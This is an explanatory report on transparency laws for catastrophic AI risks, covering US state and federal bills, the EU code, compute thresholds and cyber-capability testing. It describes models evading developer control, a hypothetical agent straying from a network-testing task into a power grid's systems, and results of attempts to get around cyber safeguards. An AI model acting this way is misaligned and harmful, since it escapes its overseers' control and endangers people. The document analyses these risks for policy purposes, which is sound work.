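# Transparency Requirements for Catastrophic AI Risks: Cyber-attacks, Biological Weapons and Long-Range Autonomy

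## Where the disclosure rules came from and what they require

Transparency requirements for catastrophic AI risks are laws and codes of practice that oblige developers of the most capable AI models to disclose what they know about those models' gravest dangers. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed, the European Union has parallel rules, and a federal bill went before the US Congress in July 2026. The core obligations are similar everywhere. A company must document how it tests its models for danger, publish a summary of the results, and report serious incidents to the government.

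### What a developer knows that outsiders do not

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a very broad range of data so that it can be used for many purposes. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples from March 2025. A list of named models would be out of date within months, so the US state laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

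A frontier model acquires its abilities in training, so its developer has to find out afterwards what it can do, by setting it tasks such as breaking into a simulated computer network or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. The most informative tests use a version without safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a capable model from causing harm). Outsiders with ordinary accounts cannot run those tests. If the public version refuses a question about a pathogen, they learn that the safeguard worked but not what the model would have answered without it. The developer also holds the records of how customers use the model, and it may use new models internally before anyone outside the company knows about them. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" across the industry, with gaps in what companies publish about their security practices, their testing before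 release and the effects of their models afterwards.

Three AI dangers concern lawmakers most. A model may find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, either for an attacker or on its own. It may give people without expert training the help they need to make or release a biological weapon. A model with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions toward a goal without human direction, may do things its developer never intended and resist attempts to stop it.

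### Why disclosure came before stricter rules

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a model, and a regulator decides whether the model is safe enough. A ban makes that decision in advance for every company. A disclosure law leaves the decision to the company but requires it to publish the rules it used and its test results. California's law gives no official the power to approve a launch. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI itself argued for licenses in 2023. But the stricter proposals have all failed in the United States.

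The main argument for starting with disclosure is that lawmakers do not yet know enough to write anything stricter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so quickly, early rules may lock in safety practices that do not work, but waiting leaves people exposed. A disclosure law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence while it regulates. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to explain their reasons, and government bodies check their claims. The resulting evidence can support a stricter law later or show that one is unnecessary.

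The argument depends on having enough time and good evidence, and that evidence comes from the firms a stricter law would bind. The case for waiting on cyber-attacks is weaker now than it was in 2025. Ziosi and co-authors note that models have since found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They also want California to go beyond disclosure by building its capacity to evaluate models and making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

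### The four kinds of document

A safety framework sets out a developer's standing rules on which test results would count as dangerous, what the developer will do if a model reaches them, how it protects the model's files from theft, and how it decides on release and internal use. US state laws call this document a "frontier AI framework". Developers must review it at least once a year and publish material changes within 30 days. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes these terms as nearly the same in the state laws and the federal draft of June 2026.

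A system card accompanies a particular model and summarizes its tests, capabilities and safeguards. The state laws require much of this content under the name "transparency report", along with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The framework and the card are most useful when read together. If the developer sets in advance the test score that it will treat as dangerous, and then publishes the model's score, any reader can check its conclusion. Readers can't do this if the developer has promised only to act on "significant" risk, because almost any score is consistent with that promise.

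In a risk report, a developer regularly assesses the overall risk from all of its models, taking its safeguards into account. This includes risks that are not tied to any one launch. A model used only by the developer's own staff might not get a system card, but it should be covered in the risk report.

The fourth document is the incident report, which the developer files with a government office after what the US laws call a critical safety incident. Typical incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of a model's files, or loss of control of a model.

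### From voluntary publication to state law

Up to 2024, American developers published such documents voluntarily. Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had similar frameworks. In May 2024, leading companies jointly made the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, for which CSIS counts 20 signatories. The companies kept these commitments unevenly. CSIS cites one tracker that gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. It also cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

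California had meanwhile tried to enact a much stronger law. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have put duties on model developers, auditors and the operators of the computing clusters that developers use, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Industry fought the bill hard, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller models might prove as dangerous.

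Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to work out what the state should do. Their working group published the *California Report* (Bommasani et al.) on June 17, 2025. The report endorsed no bill but set out a principle of "trust but verify," under which companies would use their own expertise to manage the risks, publish what they do, and be open to checks by others. To make those checks possible, the report recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release.

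Three weeks later, on July 7, Anthropic proposed a disclosure law of its own in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The law would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it, and release a system card with each model. It would also make lying about compliance illegal. Anthropic argued from the lack of evidence too, writing that views differ on whether models could cause catastrophes and that disclosure would help policymakers find out. It added that companies can withdraw voluntary disclosures whenever they like, but not those required by law. Anthropic already published these documents, so the law would have required little change from it while binding competitors who published less. This helps explain why a developer wanted the law, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

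Two days later, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, which until then had protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the bill would now also require the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and to report critical incidents. It described this as writing the companies' voluntary commitments into law. The July version also required developers to hire outside evaluators. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill reached Newsom, who signed it in September 2025, so a developer now has to say only whether it used any.

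New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also lost provisions as it was revised. The legislature passed it in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Early versions required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but later versions did neither. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, a common arrangement in New York. The amended text of March 2026 follows SB 53 closely, including its revenue threshold.

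Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires the same framework, transparency report and incident report as the other two laws, but unlike them it kept a compulsory outside audit in its final version. Fortune's opinion article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) took the Illinois law as a sign that the states are building on one another's work and in effect setting a national standard, which would undercut the complaint that they are creating a patchwork.

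### The European code

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes similar obligations. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The act says little about how to do this, but a code of practice for general-purpose AI provides the detail. Signing the code gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still comply with the act and show in some other way that it does.

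Those duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but nobody could enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models for testing, impose fines, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which goes well beyond disclosure. The Commission's AI Office describes private technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" and intends to use the formal powers where talks are not enough. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) calls the office's future use of those powers hard to predict. The law firm also notes that companies generally have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

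These instruments resemble one another partly because the same people worked on them. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired the group that drafted the European code's measures for reducing risk. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the *California Report* and vice-chair of the code's group on transparency. Cuéllar, who co-led the *California Report* and helped write the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic. This overlap makes the agreement between California, New York, Illinois and Brussels weaker evidence that they have found the right rules than if separate groups had reached it. Most other countries have much less in place. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, reviewed 24 of them and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near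 misses.

### The federal bill and where each instrument stands

The Trump administration opposed the state laws from the start, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court. Attitudes in Washington changed in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. An executive order in June set up a voluntary program for developers to give the government early access to their models.

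On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. They had not formally introduced it at the time, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft included most of the state laws' disclosure duties and added a review every six months by a licensed outside body. In exchange, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which Future of Privacy Forum expected to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because of what it would take away from the states.

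The part on frontier models became a separate bill on July 23. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would have to publish a framework within a year of enactment and pay for a yearly outside audit of their compliance with it. Licensed assessors would also judge whether the very largest developers' precautions are adequate. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors still promise a uniform national standard in place of a patchwork of state regulations.

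The table shows the status of each instrument. SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. CSIS gives a start date one year later, but this appears to be a mistake, since a California statute signed in September normally takes effect the following January. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law should take effect the same day, which is the state's default for bills that pass by the end of May and set no other date.

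| Instrument | Status | Takes effect | Outside audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | January 1, 2026 | No; the developer discloses whether it used outside evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, rewritten March 2026 | January 1, 2027 | No; same disclosure as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | January 1, 2027 (expected) | Yes |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for older models | The code requires outside evaluation of models, with exceptions for models similar to a safe one and for cases where no qualified evaluator can be found |
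| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026; its frontier-model part became the FRONTIER Act | No date | Yes, every six months |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In committee as of September 2026 | Framework and first audit due one year after enactment | Yes, every year, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers |

If the federal bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in late August one of them, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained, after an incident that involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the day the bill was introduced.

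## Defining the risks and the companies covered

The main disclosure duties in the state laws apply only to dangers that meet the definition of "catastrophic risk". If a company finds a danger outside that definition, these laws do not require the company to disclose it.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define the term in almost the same words. Both begin with a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of the model, will materially contribute to a very large harm. The California text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI laws, sets the bar at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or lost or damaged property worth more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

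- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the weapons route);
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision (the unsupervised route);
- evades the control of its developer or user (the evasion route).

A threshold of 50 people is low for a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reserves the word for harms such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The lower threshold suits a disclosure law, which is meant to reveal dangers while the damage is still small enough to recover from. But the statutes set no numerical threshold for probability. If two companies each estimate a 1-in-500 chance per year of an attack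 that kills 60 people, one might consider that risk material and report it while the other leaves it out, and it would be hard to show that either had broken the law.

Both statutes exclude three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that a model gives out if people can already get it in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, such as an intelligence agency's authorized break-in to a foreign network. The third is risk of harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

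The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also provides that a loss in the value of shares is not property damage, so a breach that cuts a company's market value by $40 billion is not a catastrophe in New York for that reason alone. California's law covers "tangible or intangible property" and has no such exception, so a lawyer there could argue that the loss in share value counts.

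### Four test cases

The cases below are invented. The last column shows how the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would apply to each one.

| Case | Harm | Catastrophic under SB 53 and RAISE? | Under the FRONTIER Act (July text)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes and releases a pathogen after five months of advice from a model | 12 deaths, 60 serious injuries | Yes, if the help was expert-level | Yes, if the help was not publicly available |
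| A criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid | $2 billion in wrecked equipment | Probably not | Probably, as help with a "cyber weapon" |
| An agent attacks the same grid with nobody supervising it | $2 billion in wrecked equipment | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupervised agent tricks 2.75 million people out of $400 each | $1.1 billion in thefts | Only if the thefts are a single incident | Only if the thefts are a single incident |

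In the pathogen case, the 72 victims easily exceed the casualty threshold, but the exclusion for public information is harder to apply. Suppose the model's advice consisted of 40 facts, all of which a determined reader could have found in textbooks and journals. On a narrow reading, the exclusion applies and the case falls outside the definition. But the novice probably needed more than the facts. The model also selected those 40 from many thousands, put them in order, and worked out why the third attempt had failed, and the novice could not have found that help in a library in a substantially similar form.

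The broader reading seems better, because the exclusion refers only to "information" while the weapons route refers to "assistance". Under the narrower reading, a developer only has to check whether the model reveals unpublished facts, whereas the broader one requires a much more expensive test of whether novices get further with the model than without it.

The FRONTIER Act drops "expert-level" and covers any assistance "that is not publicly available". It would therefore cover a model that gives student-level help with an unpublished method, which the state laws might not. The meaning of "publicly available" also matters more under the Act, because some form of the phrase appears in both the rule and its exception.

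The directed attack on the power grid causes twice the damage that the state laws require, but it still seems to fall outside them. It involves no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A criminal chooses the target and approves every step, so the model is not acting without meaningful human oversight. The model also does not evade its user's control, because it does what the user wants. If the criminal tricked it into ignoring its safeguards, it was the criminal, not the model, who evaded the developer's control.

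A court might read the law more broadly. "Meaningful" oversight could mean oversight by someone trying to prevent harm, so a criminal's oversight would not count. The California legislature's own findings also list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers, and they mention malicious use as well as malfunction. Lawmakers had no obvious reason to cover a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen but not one who uses it to black out a city, so the gap looks more like a drafting accident than a policy. But a company deciding what to put in its framework will start from the plain wording, which allows it to leave out human-directed attacks of any size.

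The July bill narrows this gap by adding cyber weapons to the weapons route, which applies whether or not a human is in charge, but it doesn't define a cyber weapon. Malicious code that the model wrote for the attack would presumably qualify. It is less clear that anyone developed or released a weapon if the criminal logged in with stolen passwords, learned from the model which settings to change, and used the grid's own control software to burn out its transformers.

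The state laws apply when no criminal is directing the agent. For example, if a company tells an agent to test the defenses of its own network and the agent goes on to enter the grid operator's systems, that is an unsupervised cyberattack, and perhaps also an evasion of the user's control. It is harder to classify an attack in which a human glanced at and approved only three of the agent's 400 actions. The statutes do not specify how much attention makes oversight "meaningful", and such cases will become more common as models get better at working alone.

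The cost of the damage can also be uncertain. If only $700 million of the $2 billion were wrecked equipment and the rest were sales lost during the blackout, the case would depend on whether lost sales count as a loss of property. New York's lawmakers explicitly excluded share values, which suggests they expected some other intangible losses to count.

In the theft case, the agent's conduct fits the unsupervised route, which includes theft by false pretense, and the total is over $1 billion. It is less clear whether the 2.75 million thefts count as a single incident. They might if one agent ran one campaign on one instruction, but they almost certainly don't if thousands of unconnected customers each ran their own copy of the agent, even though the victims lose the same amount. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have avoided this problem because, as Future of Privacy Forum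 noted, it left out the words "single incident", but the July bill put them back.

The limit to a "single incident" is justified because without it, every widely used model could count as a catastrophic risk. Hundreds of millions of people use the leading models, and over a few years almost any of those models will have played some part in more than $1 billion of ordinary fraud. Lawmakers could define an incident the way insurance contracts often do, by treating losses with a common cause as one event. If a flaw let the same scam run through one model two million times, that would count as one incident, while unrelated frauds would be counted separately.

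### Which risks belong on the list

The state laws name risks only through the three routes. Other instruments list risks directly, and their lists overlap but are not identical. The EU code calls its categories "systemic risks". Anthropic (2026) set out four "enumerated risks" in its June policy proposal, which is separate from its safety framework. The Great American AI Act draft largely followed the state laws, so it shares their column in the table.

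| Risk | State laws and Great American AI Act draft | EU code | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Cyber-attack | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Yes | Not listed separately | Not listed separately |
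| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No |
| Automated research and development | No | Not listed separately | Yes |

Harmful manipulation means using a model to change what people believe or do, through deception or targeted persuasion, on a scale that matters to a whole society. Anthropic's list includes automated research because it could worsen the other three risks. A model that can do research on its own, in AI or another key field, could bring dangerous biological or cyber capabilities sooner than anyone had planned for, or make a loss of control harder to reverse.

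The argument for a short list of risks is mostly about measurement. Every category needs a test, a result that counts as dangerous, and people who can judge both. According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, places three domains within the current consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behavior. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal regime, objects that there is no agreed method for evaluating loss of control, self-improvement, or even cyber and biological capability. A company required to report on seven categories might complete the paperwork for all of them without testing any of them well.

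Manipulation also raises a political difficulty, at least in the United States. When a government requires companies to measure how persuasive their models are, it comes close to telling them which opinions a model may argue for. The draft Great American AI Act shows how sensitive this is. Its free speech section would require a study of how government pressures AI companies over content, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

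Supporters of a longer list can reply that the consensus partly reflects what companies already know how to test. Chin took three categories from leading laboratories' assessments, split loss of control into sudden and gradual forms, and added environmental and geopolitical risk. Chin also found the categories in earlier surveys of catastrophic AI risk "fairly subjective". A law that covers only the dangers companies already measure will produce little evidence about any others.

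A longer list would not by itself bring in all six of Chin's risks. In a gradual loss of control, people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. This involves no single incident, so the state definition would exclude it even if legislators named it in the statute. The definition would also exclude much of what people fear from manipulation, for the same reason. The EU code can include such risks more easily because it doesn't require a certain number of deaths from one event.

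Automated research is the stronger candidate of the two additions. Developers can measure it directly from their own records of how much research their models do, and a sudden increase would be a warning about every other category. Congress has started to address it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from early December 2026, the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The act would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which goes far beyond disclosure. Representative Trahan has also published a revised FRONTIER Act, which, unlike the July text, leaves stronger state laws in place.

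### Which companies have to report

The US instruments all look at both training computation and the size of the company, but they combine the two differently.

| Instrument | Training computation | Size of company for the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 operations | More than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development |
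| Great American AI Act draft | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue; no duties at all below $50 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months; a higher tier starts at $5 billion and $10 billion |

The EU's AI Act uses the same figure as Anthropic, 10^25, and presumes that a model above it carries systemic risk. New York exempts its Empire AI research consortium and accredited colleges and universities doing academic research on AI.

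Anyone can estimate training computation from two numbers, if the developer publishes them. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct itself. That gives a rule of thumb:

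training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is one thirtieth of the state threshold and one third of Anthropic's. The further training that turned V3 into R1 added far too little compute to close that gap. R1 would therefore not have counted as a frontier model under the statute that followed the *California Report*, although the report gave it as an example of one in 2025.

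The calculation gets harder once a developer adds reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. SB 53 counts that computation as well. For example, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25 operations. If the model then learns from 12 trillion tokens of its own attempts, that adds 3.6 × 10^25, bringing the total to 9.6 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold. But generating those attempts also takes two operations per parameter per token, or another 1.2 × 10^25, which raises the total to 1.08 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The natural reading of the statute includes both, since generating the attempts is part of reinforcement learning, but the text doesn't settle the point, and a company near the threshold has a reason to prefer the smaller figure.

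### What the thresholds miss

A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, to give it part of the large one's ability for a fraction of the computation. Training a small model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fiftieth of the state threshold and also well below Anthropic's. The large model's computation doesn't count toward the small one's total, because the statutes include only a model's own training run and later modifications.

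Even a large frontier developer could release such a model without a transparency report, because the duty applies only to frontier models. The New York State Senate's early version of the RAISE Act would have addressed copying by requiring developers to describe how they test whether a model could help "create another frontier model" in a way that raises the risk of critical harm. The amended act has no such provision. Anthropic treats distillation as a security matter in its proposal, asking for channels through which developers can report unauthorized copying to the government and to each other. That might slow the copying, but it puts no duty on whoever obtains the copy.

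SB 53 also does not cover most companies that modify someone else's model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations. A start-up that downloads a frontier model and spends a week removing its safeguards would fall outside the definition because it has used only a tiny fraction of that amount.

The revenue test leaves a different gap. A laboratory could spend $3 billion a year of its investors' money and have no revenue. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one. It would have to report critical safety incidents and could not lie about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a safety framework or have to send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The only document it would have to publish is a short report of basic facts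 when it releases a model, so if it kept the model internal, the law would not require it to publish anything.

Anthropic's proposal would cover this laboratory, because spending more than $1 billion a year on research is enough, even without revenue. The July FRONTIER Act would not impose its main duties on the laboratory, because it requires both high spending and some revenue. The Act handles rapid growth better than the state laws, however. A company whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer in California until January 2028, whereas the federal test covers the previous 36 months and is reapplied every month.

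California's legislature knew that its test was incomplete. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. It chose not to impose the paperwork on those companies for now.

Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. As chips get cheaper, more companies with unremarkable models will pass 10^26 operations. As training methods improve, dangerous models will need less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, barely above Anthropic's threshold of 10^25, and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, below it. On that assumption, a threshold ten times lower would keep covering models with that ability for about two more years.

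Someone therefore has to keep revising the thresholds. In California, the Department of Technology must review them every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a federal official could raise the thresholds directly but not lower them. The official would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency," even though better algorithms are a reason to lower the computation threshold.

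### What a capability threshold would need

An alternative is to cover any model with dangerous abilities, whatever it cost to train. Anthropic expects that this may make sense in time, as the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls. This threshold would cover dangerous models that were distilled or that came from laboratories with no revenue, and would exempt a company that spent heavily on a model with no dangerous abilities.

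SB 53 lists the qualities that California's reviewers should look for in a threshold. A company should be able to tell early, ideally before training, whether the law will apply to it. The answer should be simple to work out, and outsiders should be able to check it. A threshold based on training computation meets the first two criteria, but outsiders struggle to check it because developers often keep their parameter and token counts secret. A capability threshold does badly on all three, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, and finding out takes weeks of specialist work on a version that only the developer has.

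Using test results to decide which companies are covered is also circular, since a company would have to test its model thoroughly to learn whether the law requires thorough testing. A company that wanted to avoid coverage could test half-heartedly, get a low score and report honestly that its model fell short. A rule against this would have to set a minimum standard of elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's best performance. It would also need an agreed test and passing score for each danger. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the regime it criticizes leaves the missing evaluation methods for a federal center to develop later, together with the companies being measured.

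These problems are easier to manage if a capability threshold supplements the computation threshold instead of replacing it. A low computation threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, could trigger only a cheap standard test, and a high score could trigger the full duties. The EU's AI Act already takes a similar approach. It lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk based on its capabilities and reach, and lets a developer above that threshold argue that its model poses no such risk. Regulators still have to notice the smaller model first, and a developer with no reporting duties has little reason to draw attention to it.

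## What to report about cyber-attack capability

A model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks is easier to test than its ability to help with biological weapons. A tester can set up ordinary computers as a target, have the model attack them and see whether it gets in, without hurting anyone. But the same score can mean very different things depending on how the tester obtained it, so a company that publishes only the score tells readers little.

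### Short exercises, unknown flaws and simulated networks

The easiest tests to run are short exercises called capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a piece of text, the "flag", in a system with a known weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Software can score the result, so testers can run hundreds of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release, grades its challenges from non-expert to expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model succeeded on expert challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete any expert challenge before April 2025.

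Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attack takes dozens of steps. If a model got each of 32 steps right 95% of the time, and one mistake ended the attack, it would complete only 0.95^32, or about 19%, of its attacks. A model that notices its mistakes and tries again would do much better, but short exercises barely test this ability. They also become too easy. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench, so the benchmark can't distinguish it from a stronger model.

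A harder test is to give the model real software and ask it to find flaws that nobody has reported, known as zero-day vulnerabilities. The model can't have memorized the answer, since nobody knew it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one such test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, against 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels were a poor guide to difficulty for that model. A tester who reports success on "hard" tasks should explain what made them hard, for example by stating how long they take a skilled person.

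The number of flaws a model finds is a limited measure of its cyber-attack capability. One serious flaw in a program that runs half the world's websites matters more than a thousand trivial ones in abandoned software, and some flaws are of no use to an attacker. Finding flaws also helps defenders fix them. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) previewed a speech in which the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

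A cyber range is a simulated computer network that tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The model has to get from a starting point to a goal, planning the steps itself and recovering when one fails. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Ranges resemble real attacks more closely than other tests do, but they are usually easier. AISI acknowledged that its early ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

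None of these tests can forecast how many attacks will happen. In late November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, largely with freely available hacking software and cheap open models. Most of them did not need a frontier model. Testing a frontier model can show whether good defenses would still hold against an attacker who had one.

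### The December 2026 test

AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, to find that out. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, the NCSC reviewed its design, and the work took five months. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it left none in this one. It told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no advice on how to do so.

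AISI published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

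AISI also published the conditions of the test. The table shows how a reader could go wrong if it had left each one out.

| Condition | In the test of GPT-6.2 Astra | Likely mistake if the report omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A version from before release | The result applies exactly to the model on sale |
| Safeguards | Off | Any customer can use the model this way |
| Defenders | Automated protection but no security team | The model can get past people who are watching for it |
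| Starting position | More internal access than intended, because of a setup error | The model can break in from outside |
| Planted route | None | The model only found a weakness that the testers had left for it |
| Number of runs and success rate | 12 successes in 12 runs | The success was one lucky attempt among many |
| Cost | Median of $168 | Only a rich attacker could afford it |
| Elicitation | No human help; AISI thinks better tools or a bigger budget could improve the results | This is the best the model can do |

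Leaving out the safeguards, the defenders or the starting position would make the model look more dangerous than the test showed, while leaving out any of the last four conditions would make it look less dangerous. A company that could choose which conditions to publish could therefore mislead readers in either direction without saying anything false. This is a good reason for a law or standard to specify which conditions companies must report.

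### What the safeguards and defenders change

Testing a model with its safeguards off prevents refusals from hiding what it can do, which matters if someone steals its files or gets around the safeguards. A company should report separately how well the safeguards work. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. These rates don't measure how many tries a determined attacker would need, because an attacker can learn from failed attempts what to change.

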